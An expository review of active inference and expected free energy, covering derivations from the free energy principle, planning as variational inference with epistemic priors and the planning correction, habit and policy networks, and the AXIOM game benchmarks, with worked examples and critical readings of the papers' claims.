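Both papers reproduce two earlier simulations, and the difference between the simulations shows what the theorem leaves open. In the first, an agent writes with a jointed arm. Its model contains quantities that rise and fall in turn, like populations of predators and prey, and each draws the agent's finger towards a different point as it peaks. The agent predicts the sensations of this movement, and its arm moves to fulfil the predictions, producing something like a string of letters. One of its internal states responds to downstrokes but not upstrokes, both when the agent writes and when it sees the same movements without making them. The researchers specified the rhythm directly, and the agent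 never compares alternative strokes.

In the second simulation, an agent looks at a picture of a face and has to decide whether it is upright, inverted or rotated. It can see only a small part of the picture at a time. Before each of eight eye movements, the simulation calculates EFE for the places the eye could look next and moves the eye to the one with the lowest score. Places the agent has just inspected get a higher score, because looking at them again would tell it little. This agent does compare futures, because the researchers programmed it to.

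The theorem can describe both kinds of behaviour, but it doesn't require the second kind of mechanism. A thrown ball also follows a path of least action, and it doesn't examine other paths first. Friston and colleagues also compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action. They say that neither is in itself a falsifiable theory of how things behave, and that researchers make falsifiable claims when they commit to a particular generative model. *Path integrals* says only that internal dynamics *look as if* they infer the outside world.

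The paper justifies this caution by saying that an outside observer can never see internal states. But it also notes that neuroscientists look past the blanket with brain imaging and post-mortem studies, and an engineer can read a controller's program. Researchers can therefore investigate whether a system compares options, and the answer differs between the thermostat and the eye-movement simulation.

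### A general account of agency

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, turn the physics argument into a general account of agents. They make three assumptions:

1. The agent and its environment evolve together as a random process.
2. The agent is precise, so a sufficiently detailed description of the environment's path determines everything the agent senses and does.
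3. The number of possible paths is countable, for example because time moves in steps and there are finitely many states. They expect a limiting argument to extend the result to continuous paths.

They define a decision as a choice of future autonomous path given the agent's history, and obtain the same equality between a path's improbability and its EFE. They interpret the probability of what will happen given the history alone as the agent's preferences, and the probability given both the history and a decision as its predictions. They say they do not consider what the agent represents, so the derivation applies equally to agents that calculate nothing. They introduce planning afterwards, when they explain how to simulate an agent with an algorithm that predicts and scores every possible sequence of actions.

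Da Costa and colleagues call active inference universal because any reinforcement learning agent that meets the assumptions behaves like some active inference agent. Researchers can therefore use it as a common language, rewriting two algorithms in it to compare the preferences and predictions that each implies. But the equivalence concerns only behaviour, and it covers agents that follow a fixed rule as well as agents that search, so the fact that an agent can be described this way is no evidence that it plans.

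Da Costa and colleagues also claim that EFE makes agents averse to risk. Their example is a T-maze in which one upper arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000, and the agent can leave an arm after entering it. They say an active inference agent visits the cue first and then collects a guaranteed $1,000, while an agent that maximises expected reward has no preference among the first moves.

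The paper's formula doesn't give this result if the payoffs serve as log preferences, as they do in the paper. Each state in the maze determines what the agent observes, so ambiguity is zero everywhere. The possible gain and loss in an arm average to zero, which is also the value of the cue and of staying put. Every fixed sequence of two moves therefore has the same EFE. Closed-loop planning would give the agent a reason to leave the centre, because it could use what it learned at the cue or in an arm to collect $1,000 on its second move. To prefer the cue to an arm, it would also have to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

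### Technical objections

Earlier versions of the physics argument used the probabilities of a system's states at a single moment, once the system had settled into a *steady state* where those probabilities no longer change. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) and *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) challenged the free energy principle's mathematics.

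Limits on which states influence each other do not guarantee the statistical independence the argument needs. The thermostat's reading returns to 20 degrees whatever the weather, but its heater settles at a higher output when it is colder outside. So at a given moment, the heater's output provides information about the weather that the reading doesn't. Friston and colleagues accept that independence between states requires further constraints on how the system moves.

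Using paths avoids this problem. Someone who knows the thermostat's starting total and all its readings since can work out the output, so observing it would add nothing. *Path integrals* does not assume a steady state. The more recent *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) also uses paths. It proposes a link between the principle and integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, based on maximum calibre, a method for assigning probabilities to paths.

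*Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) replies to another objection by Aguilera and colleagues, about the motion of a system's most likely state. Suppose an internal state follows a sensor with a lag, and the sensor's reading tends to drift back to normal at the same rate. When the reading is 2 units above normal, the internal state is most likely to be 1 unit above. An internal state at that value rises towards the reading, but the most likely internal value falls, because the reading is falling on average. An argument that treats these two motions as the same will get the direction wrong.

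Ramstead and Sakthivadivel acknowledge the ambiguity and say the critique has improved researchers' understanding of the principle. They also argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprise and VFE, particularly their gradients and minima.

*Path integrals* describes paths in generalised coordinates, using equations that are exact when the flow is linear but otherwise accurate only over short times. This limits the version based on paths, because planning usually matters over longer times. Da Costa and colleagues avoid this approximation by using countable paths, but their result still describes behaviour without specifying a mechanism.

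Bruineberg and colleagues question what theorists infer from Markov blankets. They distinguish the sense introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a blanket is a set of variables in a scientist's model that makes other variables independent of each other, from a second sense, in which it is a real boundary between an organism and the world. Finding a blanket in the first sense doesn't establish that there is one in the second. For example, a modeller gets a different blanket for a thermostat depending on whether they treat the air in the room as part of its surroundings or identify the air's temperature with the sensor's reading.

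*Path integrals* defends the statistical definition by arguing that a probabilistic description is all we have to work with, so we can draw boundaries only by looking for independence. It also mentions procedures for finding blankets in brain-imaging data, but says their usefulness remains to be seen. The defence explains why theorists use statistical blankets, but the boundary still depends on the choice of variables, and so does whether a thing counts as ordinary or strange.

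## Planning written as variational inference, and what has to be added

The physics argument is about which paths are probable and doesn't include a procedure an agent could use to choose one. The other attempt to connect EFE with the free energy principle starts from such a procedure, planning as inference, which Hagai Attias introduced outside active inference in 2003. If the inference an agent uses to explain its sensations, such as a sleeper's chill, could also find plans with low EFE, active inference would not need separate planning algorithms such as tree search and dynamic programming.

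Ordinary inference reasons from an effect to its probable causes. Planning as inference does the same with an effect that hasn't happened yet. The agent assumes that things will go as it wishes and asks which actions would make that probable. A sleeper who assumes that the room will be warm at dawn can infer that they probably got up and shut the window. Rewards $R$ enter the model as preferences proportional to $\exp(R)$, and Bayes' rule then gives

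$$P(a \mid \text{goal}) \propto P(a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(R) \mid a\big].$$

### Optimism about chance

Suppose an agent can take a safe action that pays 1 or a risky one that pays 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The risky action has an expected reward of 0.4, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the safe one. Planning as inference scores each action by the logarithm of its expected exponentiated reward:

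$$\text{safe: } \ln e^1 = 1, \qquad \text{risky: } \ln\big(0.1\,e^4 + 0.9\,e^0\big) = 1.85.$$

If the two actions are equally probable beforehand, inference gives the risky one a probability of 70%.

The mistake comes from assuming success. If the agent took the risky action and got what it wanted, the gamble probably succeeded, so inference raises the probability of success from 10% to 86%. This raises the expected reward from 0.4 to 3.43. Subtracting the divergence between this belief and the model's own prediction, 1.58 nats, gives the score of 1.85. Revising a belief this way makes sense once the agent has received a reward and wants to know how it came about, but believing beforehand that the gamble will succeed doesn't change the odds.

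Inference is optimistic about hidden facts in the same way. If the rat in the simplified maze enters an arm without knowing where the reward is, the expected log preference is 0, but inference scores the arm at 1.33. This is because a rat that goes left and finds a reward can conclude that the reward was on the left all along.

The harm this does depends on the size of the rewards. If we halve both payouts, the safe action scores 0.5 and the risky one 0.49, so the safe action ranks slightly higher. As rewards shrink further, the ranking approaches the ranking by expected reward.

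### The planning correction

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, proposed a correction on the grounds that an agent cannot control the randomness of its environment. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, write it as an entropy term added to VFE:

$$F_{\text{planning}} = F + \sum_t H\big[Q(a_t \mid s_{t-1})\big].$$

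The added entropy measures how undecided the agent is about what to do in each state. VFE is lower when beliefs are spread out, which is useful for beliefs about hidden causes but also rewards an agent for leaving its own actions undecided. The *planning correction* cancels that reward.

A deterministic example shows why this matters. An agent must choose between two rooms, each with ten doors, and knows what is behind every door. In the first room, every door gives a reward of 1. In the second, one door gives a reward of 2 and the rest give nothing. The agent should go to the second room and open the door with the reward of 2. Plain inference with equal prior probabilities for the doors scores the first room at 1 and the second at $\ln(0.1\,e^2 + 0.9) = 0.49$, so it favours the first. It treats the door as if it were picked at random, although the agent can choose it. The planning correction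 scores each room by its best door, which gives 1 for the first room and 2 for the second.

The correction separates the agent's choices from chance, but it does not by itself remove the agent's optimism about chance outcomes. Nuijten and colleagues describe corrected inference as equivalent to maximising expected reward, but their theorem equates it with maximising $\ln \mathbb{E}[\exp(\sum_t R_t)]$ over policies. That quantity is again 1 for the safe action and 1.85 for the risky one, so the corrected agent still gambles. It would take the safe action if its rewards were small enough, or if it had to predict outcomes with the model's own probabilities.

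### Epistemic priors

Neither plain nor corrected inference rewards an agent for gaining information. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, first released in 2025 by a group at Eindhoven University of Technology, adds that reward by changing the model instead of the objective. The agent's predictive model is $P(o,s,\pi,\theta)$, which covers future observations, states and plans. The parameters $\theta$ represent facts that stay fixed during an episode, such as which arm of a maze holds the reward. The group multiplies this model by the agent's preferences and by three *epistemic priors*, each the exponential of a quantity that EFE contains.

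| Epistemic prior | Proportional to | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| $\tilde P(\pi)$ | $\exp\big(H[Q(s \mid \pi)]\big)$ | plans that could lead to many different states |
| $\tilde P(s)$ | $\exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{Q(\theta \mid s)}\,H[Q(o \mid s,\theta)]\big)$ | states whose observations are predictable |
| $\tilde P(o,s)$ | $\exp\big(D_{KL}[Q(\theta \mid o,s) \,\Vert\, Q(\theta \mid s)]\big)$ | observations that would change beliefs about $\theta$ |

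VFE subtracts the logarithm of every factor in the model, so each prior contributes the quantity inside its exponential with the sign reversed. The preferences contribute $-\mathbb{E}[\ln P(s \mid C)]$ and the prior on plans contributes $-H[Q(s \mid \pi)]$, which add up to risk. The prior on states contributes ambiguity. The remaining prior subtracts *novelty*, the expected information gain about $\theta$. The result is

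$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(\pi)}\big[G(\pi)\big] + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ln \frac{Q(o,s,\pi,\theta)}{P(o,s,\pi,\theta)}\right]}_{\text{complexity}} + \text{constant},$$

where $G$ is risk plus ambiguity minus novelty. Complexity is the cost of believing something other than what the predictive model implies. Minimising $F$ gives each plan the probability

$$Q(\pi) = \sigma\big(\ln P(\pi) - G(\pi) - C(\pi)\big),$$

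where $C(\pi)$ is the part of the complexity that comes from predictions under that plan. The paper notes that Friston and colleagues had published a comparable formula in 2021. What it adds is a free energy whose minimum is this formula.

Because of the complexity term, an agent that minimises the augmented VFE can prefer a plan that standard EFE would reject. Suppose the gamble's two outcomes are separate, visible states. Standard EFE uses the model's own predictions. After dropping a constant and reversing the sign so that higher is better, it scores the safe action 1 and the risky one 0.73, which includes a bonus of 0.33 for its uncertain result, so the safe action wins. Under the augmented VFE, inference can also adjust the belief about the outcome. This adds some complexity but makes the prediction more favourable, and the risky action's score rises to 2.38, so the agent prefers it.

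These priors are also unusual because they depend on $Q$, the beliefs that inference is supposed to compute, whereas a prior normally records what an agent assumes before it starts. The agent must therefore find beliefs that minimise the free energy of a model that those same beliefs define. The group's optimiser found stable solutions, but sometimes slowly. In a T-maze, the free energy appeared to settle after about 500 steps, while the probability of going to the cue kept rising for another thousand. The agent succeeded in every trial at only one of the learning rates tested.

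### Mazes, a knob and a locked door

The T-maze in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* has an extra junction, so an agent needs four moves to visit the cue and return to an arm. Over 200 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and always reached the reward. Agents using plain inference reached the reward in 48% of episodes, and those using inference with only the planning correction did so in 52%, but neither ever visited the cue. Agents using two existing planning methods, sophisticated inference and the standard comparison of fixed plans, also reached the reward in every episode.

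The group designed its Reactivity Maze to separate plans from policies. Five positions form a ring, and a knob with settings from 0 to 4 determines how reliably the agent can move between them. At setting 4, every move works. At lower settings, the agent may fall into a safe pit, which gives a reward of 0.33 and has no exit. With the knob at 4, finishing at the correct position gives a reward of 1 and finishing at a wrong one gives −1. A cue identifies the correct position but then moves the agent to a random position on the ring. A policy can allow for this by specifying a move for each position, but a fixed sequence of moves cannot.

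| Method, 200 episodes | Reached the goal | Visited the cue | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFE with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sophisticated inference | 94% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Standard EFE, fixed plans | 61% | 66% | 0.56 |
| Planning correction only | 17% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Plain inference | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |

The gap between the first and third rows supports the group's argument for policies, which its method takes from the beliefs $Q(a_t \mid s_{t-1})$. The agent using plain inference always chose the safe pit and earned more than the agent using inference with the planning correction, so optimism didn't lead to reckless choices in this task.

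DoorKey is a larger test from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds for reinforcement learning. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 6-by-6 area, and it can see only the nine squares around it. The sophisticated and fixed-plan agents could not run on DoorKey because their software, pymdp, has to list every state and observation. Storing the agent's beliefs in one table took 180,256 numbers even for the small T-maze. For DoorKey, the group split the beliefs into a separate factor for each time step, so their size grew in proportion to the horizon.

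Over 100 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors and the agent with only the planning correction each succeeded 89% of the time, while plain inference succeeded 4% of the time. The agent with only the planning correction took slightly fewer steps on average, 27 compared with 31. The paper concludes that the planning correction is necessary in this environment and that the epistemic priors make no difference. However, it defines the free energy of its full method with the epistemic priors and without the planning correction. On that definition, the priors alone raised success from 4% to 89%, so either addition was enough to reach 89%.

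The agent's failure to visit the cue in the first two tasks can also be explained more narrowly, by a limit on its planned actions rather than a lack of epistemic priors. These actions can depend on where the agent is, but not on what the cue has shown it. The earlier closed-loop planner did not have this limit, and it visited the cue for the sake of reward alone. The priors compensate for the limit, much as Wei's information bonus does for open-loop planning.

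### Combining the two corrections

Nuijten and colleagues argue that putting EFE inside VFE does not yet produce planning. They rewrite the epistemic priors as entropies, one set for each time step, and then add the planning correction. With their terms regrouped, the full objective is

$$F + \sum_t \Big( \underbrace{H[Q(a_t \mid s_{t-1})]}_{\text{planning correction}} - \underbrace{H[Q(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_t)]}_{\text{uncertain results}} + \underbrace{H[Q(o_t \mid s_t,\theta)]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \underbrace{I[o_t;\theta \mid s_t]}_{\text{novelty}} \Big),$$

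where $F$ is the VFE of the model with preferences and no epistemic priors. Without the planning correction, the objective still pays the agent to leave its actions open, as in the example of the two rooms. The policy extracted from such beliefs need not achieve the low score that inference assigned to them.

They compute the result by *message passing*, in which each factor of the model repeatedly sends its neighbours a summary of what it implies about the variables they share. The added entropies don't fit this scheme directly, because each depends on a ratio of beliefs. The solution uses the identity

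$$H\big[Q(o \mid s)\big] = \min_r \mathbb{E}_Q\big[-\ln r(o \mid s)\big],$$

where $r$ is an auxiliary distribution that equals $Q(o \mid s)$ at the minimum. The algorithm keeps one such distribution for each entropy, builds it into the corresponding factor and updates it along with the messages. Entropies with a plus sign call for minimising over $r$, and those with a minus sign call for maximising, so the algorithm has to look for a balance point instead of a simple minimum. Nuijten and colleagues have no proof that it will find one, and they slow the updates by an amount that they choose separately for each task.

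They tested the additions on three grid worlds with 1,000 episodes per method.

- In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross slippery ice without knowing where two holes are. A scan makes its sensors almost perfect for the rest of the episode.
- In RockSample, three rocks may each be good or bad. Collecting a good one pays 2, collecting a bad one costs 3 and leaving the grid pays 1. The agent can check a rock's quality, less reliably from a distance.
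- In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among pits and a monster, guided by noisy signs of what is nearby. A scan sharpens those signs for one step.

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, mean reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
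| Full EFE planning | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

Risk-minimising planning adds the planning correction and the term for uncertain results, but not ambiguity or novelty. Its gain in Wumpus World should be treated with some caution, because in a separate test it converged in at most 40% of runs there. It loses its advantage in RockSample, where every move has a certain result and the term for uncertain results is therefore zero.

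An earlier message-passing method from the group includes ambiguity but leaves out novelty, so its results show how the two differ. It alternates between updating the beliefs and recalculating the priors. In Frozen Lake it succeeded in 95.6% of episodes, about as often as the full method, because a scan there leads to states with clearer observations. In Wumpus World a scan makes observations clearer for only one step, so it is useful only for learning the layout. The earlier method succeeded in 5.0% of episodes there, no better than the planning correction alone.

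In RockSample the full method did about as well as possible. On average, one and a half of the three rocks are good, so a perfect agent would earn about 4, including the reward for leaving. Every other method went straight to the exit. Nuijten and colleagues explain that collecting an unchecked rock loses half a point on average, so checking has no value without the novelty term. That is true for planners whose later actions cannot depend on the reading. But the reading is always correct from a rock's own square, so a closed-loop planner that counted only reward would gain an average of one point per rock by checking it and collecting it only if it was good.

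The full method plans with its current beliefs about $\theta$ and does not update them on imagined observations. It can therefore reward the same information more than once, as the rat with fixed plans did. Here too, replanning after every real observation limits the effect of this double counting.

The experiments support adding the information terms more strongly than they support the claim that planning needs both corrections. The argument for combining them is so far mainly mathematical. Nuijten and colleagues never test the full method without the planning correction. The only method they test without it is plain inference, which also lacks the information terms. Adding the planning correction to plain inference made no clear difference in Frozen Lake, no difference in RockSample and a difference of about four percentage points in Wumpus World. In the group's earlier paper, the method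 with epistemic priors but no planning correction scored 100% in both mazes and 89% in DoorKey.

### Derived or built in

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* presents its result as bringing planning under the principle that governs perception and learning. This is correct for the computation, since one optimiser can now handle all three, and researchers can use the approximations that have made variational inference practical elsewhere, as the group did in DoorKey. The result is much weaker as support for the claim that the free energy principle *implies* planning with EFE.

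The same construction works for any score. If a modeller assigns a number $K(\pi)$ to each plan and multiplies the predictive model by $\exp(-K(\pi))$, the VFE equals the expected value of $K$ plus complexity. $K$ could be EFE, one of Millidge and colleagues' rival scores, empowerment or the number of left turns in the plan. With the last of these, minimising VFE would produce an agent that tends to avoid left turns, but that tendency would come from the modeller's choice of $K$ rather than from the free energy principle. The paper acknowledges that its priors are "constructed so that the VFE decomposes" into EFE and complexity.

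A defender could answer that the modeller also puts preferences into the model, and that active inference has never claimed to derive those. This is a fair defence of the method, but it implies that the designer or evolution has to supply curiosity, just as they have to supply a liking for warmth. Epistemic priors also raise a problem that preferences don't, because preferences stay fixed while the agent works out what to do. With epistemic priors, changing the beliefs changes the model as well, so the VFE is no longer an upper bound on surprise under one fixed model, which was the original reason for minimising it. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, makes a similar point about EFE, which he says "is not a VFE against any fixed model".

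Waldeck also found that the information term can disappear under a common approximation. Agents that learn the probabilities in their models usually treat their beliefs about those probabilities as independent of their beliefs about states and observations, because this keeps the updates simple. Under that assumption, an imagined observation can't teach the agent anything about its model, so novelty is zero and the agent has no reason to experiment. Waldeck avoids this by giving every future time step its own copy of the unknown probabilities, and reports that his agent then reached the goal in every episode of two grid tasks. The free energy principle doesn't determine which approximation an agent should use, so it doesn't determine whether the agent will be curious about its model.

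The planning correction is a separate addition that changes the objective. In Nuijten and colleagues' theorem, it amounts to choosing the policy under which the agent's preferred future is most probable. Both additions also require a model of future actions, which the thermostat lacks. The Eindhoven results show in detail how to express planning as VFE minimisation once a modeller has decided that the agent should plan, and what the modeller has to add. Because the modeller builds planning in, the results do not derive it.

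### Information seeking as a constraint

Kouw (August 2026), from the same university, makes the addition explicit in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*. He argues that the outcomes an agent wants "should not be viewed as a priori knowledge". He proposes leaving epistemic priors out of the model and instead requiring the agent's plans to provide a minimum amount of information.

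Kouw first makes the agent predict the future with its model's own probabilities. This removes optimism about chance, because inference can no longer raise the odds of a payout. The safe action now scores 1 and the risky one 0.4. It also leaves the free energy with no reward for information, in line with Millidge and colleagues' objection to EFE. He then requires the expected information gain to be at least as large as the entropy of the agent's preferences. A standard method for optimising under constraints turns this requirement into a weight $\gamma$ on information:

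$$Q(\pi) \propto P(\pi)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(o_t \mid C)\big] + \gamma\, I\big[s_t,\theta;\,o_t \mid \pi\big]\Big).$$

If the agent would gather enough information anyway, $\gamma$ is 0 and the agent has no curiosity. Otherwise, the algorithm raises $\gamma$ until the plans meet the requirement. At $\gamma = 1$ the formula is the same as that of EFE, and over 200 trials in a T-maze the agent's plan probabilities matched those of an EFE agent to within rounding error.

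If no plan can provide the required information, $\gamma$ grows without limit, so Kouw caps it at 1,000. It reached this cap in his main test, a grid where the cue lies at the end of a dead-end corridor. His agent always visited the cue and found the reward in 84% of trials. A standard EFE agent with the same preferences never visited the cue and found the reward in 45%. Those preferences treated an outcome without a reward as just as improbable as a loss, so each step of delay counted as heavily as a wrong guess. When Kouw gave the EFE agent preferences that penalised losses more than waiting, it always visited the cue and found the reward in all but one of 200 trials.

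Kouw presents $\gamma$ as a quantity the agent solves for instead of one a designer tunes. In a further experiment with lower requirements, $\gamma$ did take intermediate values. When $\gamma$ reaches its cap, however, the designer's limit sets the weight, and information matters a thousand times as much as under EFE. An agent with that weight would take the gamble just to see how it turned out, and would watch the screen of random symbols for as long as it could. A milder problem appeared when Kouw added a gate whose destination the agent could learn only by using it. His agent tried the gate in each of the first 29 trials before it turned to the cue, and chose correctly in 90.5% of 200 trials. An EFE agent stopped trying the gate after 15 trials and reached 95.5%.

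In this formulation, EFE is one member of a family of scores, and the constraint does not single out $\gamma = 1$. Kouw's agent also plans in the literal sense, because in the grid, with three actions and a six-step horizon, it predicts and scores all 729 possible plans before every move.

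## Learned habits and policy networks in place of planning

An agent that faces the same grid every day has little reason to score 729 plans before every move, because most of the scores will be the same as the day before. It could store the results and act on them, as the rat with a completed dynamic programming table does, and so have low EFE without looking ahead when it acts. Active inference researchers have also tried to give agents such a policy by strengthening a prior over actions through repetition, storing the results of earlier planning, or training a neural network to produce the actions.

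### Habit priors and stored plans

In the standard scheme, a plan's prior probability depends only on its EFE. In *Active inference and learning*, Friston and colleagues (2016) added a habit, a prior over actions that grows stronger with repetition. In a simple version, the agent counts how often it has taken each action, and the habit $E(a)$ is that action's share of the total. The agent then chooses with probability

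$$P(a) \propto E(a)\,\exp(-G(a)).$$

This saves computation only if the agent stops calculating $G$ and acts on the habit $E$ alone, which works only if $E$ ranks the actions in the same order as $G$. Counting past actions strengthens whatever the agent did, so a rat that planned badly in its first hundred trials will have a bad habit.

Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019) proposed storing the results of planning for reuse. In the maze with a cue, the rat could store the answer "the cue indicated left, so enter the left arm" and look it up on the next trial. The answer stays correct as long as the inputs to the calculation don't change, including where the arms lead, how reliable the cue is and what the rat prefers. The rat also has to recognise when it is in the same situation again, which for an agent that seeks information includes being as unsure as it was before.

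### Training a network to act

An agent with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so it can rarely reuse a stored answer. A neural network can generalise from the situations it was trained on to similar ones. *Deep active inference* refers to agents that use neural networks to represent the generative model, the beliefs or the choice of action.

Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference*, show the drawbacks of learning a model but no policy. In their version of the mountain car task, the agent received only a noisy reading of the car's position. Small networks learned a model of the car's motion from random driving. The agent then looked 90 time steps ahead and could switch between left and right every 30 steps, so it had eight sequences to compare. Even with the car starting at rest, the agent chose to reverse up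 the opposite slope only after the researchers gave ambiguity ten times its usual weight. The risk term penalised every step spent away from the goal, so it favoured driving straight at the hill.

Çatal and colleagues acknowledge that searching the complete tree takes a lot of computation, and suggest training a policy network on the actions that the planner chose. Machine learning researchers call this *amortisation*, because the agent does the computation during training and reuses the result afterwards. They also describe two alternatives. Kai Ueltzhöffer trained a model and a policy together with an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a network and moves towards those that score best. Beren Millidge (2020) trained a network to estimate EFE itself as a function of the state, much as reinforcement learning estimates long-run reward.

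A network of this last kind can learn by *bootstrapping*, in which its own estimate for the next state becomes part of the target for the current one:

$$\hat G(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; g(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat G(s',a')\big].$$

Here $g$ is the EFE of the next step alone, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the following state and action. This recursion has the same structure as the one in sophisticated inference, but the agent doesn't work through it when it acts. It gets one number per action from the network and takes the action with the lowest number.

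### A habit network that guides a search

In *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (2020), Fountas, Mediano and colleagues combined a policy network, which they call the habitual network, with Monte Carlo tree search. This search explores a sample of possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had already paired a policy network with tree search in 2017.

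At each decision, the agent starts from its best estimate of the current state and extends the tree one imagined action at a time. It predicts the result with its learned model, calculates the EFE and, as *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) explains in its account of the same agent, passes the cost back towards the root. The habit network suggests actions in states the search has not yet reached. Elsewhere, it adds a bonus to the estimated score of each action:

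$$U(s,a) = \tilde G(s,a) + c\,\frac{Q(a \mid s)}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where higher values are better, $Q(a \mid s)$ is the network's probability for the action and $N$ counts how often the search has tried it. The search therefore tries habitual actions first, but their advantage shrinks with each visit. The agent finally draws its action in proportion to the visits. The network trains on the actions that the agent carries out, so it gradually comes to imitate the search.

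The search stops early if one action's share of the visits exceeds an even share by more than a set threshold. A strong habit concentrates the visits and so tends to shorten the search, but the published algorithm never relies on the network alone. In the main task, which had four actions, the default threshold was 0.8. An even share was 0.25, so no action could exceed it by more than 0.75, and under the published rule the agent always ran the maximum of 300 rounds. Fountas and colleagues report that performance peaked at about this threshold. In their other task, it peaked with 16 rounds and a threshold of about 0.1.

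The main task was to sort shapes by moving each one across the bottom edge of an image at the right place. Producing the learning curves took about 10 hours for each agent that acted from habit or looked one step ahead, and about four days for each that used the full search. Among agents that looked only one step ahead, those whose objective included information gain collected similar rewards to those without it, but visited more positions. Fountas and colleagues accept that it isn't clear whether full EFE has any advantage over simple reward-seeking when reward is the goal.

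The other task, from the three-dimensional Animal-AI environments, required the agent to approach green objects and avoid red ones. The published version of the paper adds a comparison with three reinforcement learning methods on this task. The agent did considerably better than two of them and about as well as the third, PPO, which trains a policy network and uses no search when it acts. The comparison is rough because the three methods ran with default settings, but it gives no evidence that the agent needed its search.

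*Active Inference Meeting Energy-Efficient Control of Parallel and Identical Machines* (2024) applies the same kind of habit network to factory equipment. The network's input is a single state sampled from the agent's beliefs, so it lacks information that matters for curiosity, namely whether the agent knows that state or is guessing.

Suppose the rat has to walk from the centre through a passage to the cue, and back the same way to reach an arm. A planning rat is at the centre twice on each trial. It heads for the passage the first time, when it is unsure which side the reward is on, and enters an arm the second time, when it knows. Both actions therefore occur equally often in the state "at the centre, reward on the left", and a network trained on these trials gives each a probability of 50%. A rat that relied on this network would guess an arm on its first move half the time.

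A network that received the rat's beliefs as input could distinguish the two visits. Friston and colleagues' argument that an agent cannot learn to be curious therefore applies to networks that receive only an observation or a sampled state. It does not rule out a curious policy that takes beliefs as input, although the network has to learn it from far more varied inputs.

### AXIOM

Later work from Friston's group focused more on learning a model quickly. In *From pixels to planning*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) built hierarchical models that learn from expert play in simple video games. Their agent then acts to bring about the consequences its model predicts. They chose not to benchmark its performance. *AXIOM* (2025), from the company VERSES, adapts their approach to learning a model's structure and reports benchmarks.

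The AXIOM agent learns to play simple games from screen pixels, without neural networks. It assumes from the start that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways and occasionally interact. One part of its model groups pixels into objects, a second sorts the objects into types, a third collects patterns of motion such as falling or bouncing, and a fourth learns when objects switch between these patterns and when rewards follow. The agent adds a component when it sees something its model can't explain, and every 500 frames it merges redundant components.

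AXIOM plans before every move, as the Eindhoven agents of 2026 do. Three possible actions give about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ sequences of 32 moves, so the agent samples 512 of them and simulates each three times. It scores them by predicted reward plus 0.1 times the expected information gain about how objects interact. This weight has the same effect as multiplying the preferences by ten in Wei's analysis. The agent carries out the first move of the best sequence and then plans again. It has no policy network, but it reuses some earlier planning. It draws about half of its next candidates at random and most of the others from the moves that did well last time, and it always reconsiders its previous best plan.

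VERSES tested the agent on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games it designed for this purpose. Agents score +1 for successes and −1 for failures over 10,000 steps. The two rivals, BBF and DreamerV3, act without searching. BBF learns the value of actions directly from experience, while DreamerV3 practises inside a learned model during training and then acts from a policy network. The table gives mean total reward over ten runs.

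| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate (fly between pipes) | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce (Pong) | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross (cross a busy road) | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive (avoid other cars) | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode (catch bombs) | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits (catch fruit, avoid rocks) | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold (collect coins, avoid dogs) | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
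| Hunt (collect items, avoid obstacles) | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact (Breakout) | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump (jump over obstacles) | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the highest mean of the three systems in six games and tied for the highest in two. Its mean was lower than both rivals' in Cross and Drive, although *AXIOM* claims that the system did at least as well as both in every game. Its advantage is largest when experience is limited. When VERSES gave BBF 100,000 steps of Hunt, BBF reached about the score AXIOM had reached in 10,000. In Gold, both rivals improved with the extra steps but stayed below AXIOM.

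These results don't isolate the benefit of planning, because AXIOM also starts with assumptions about objects that the agents it was compared with lack. A policy network trained on AXIOM's model would be a better comparison. VERSES ran all the tests itself, but the games and code are public, so other groups can check the scores.

#### Removing information gain

Removing the information-gain term raised the mean score in eight of the ten games. Most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, with Cross and Drive as the clearest exceptions. VERSES explains that collisions are informative while the agent is still learning their effects, so a curious agent has several and loses a point for each.

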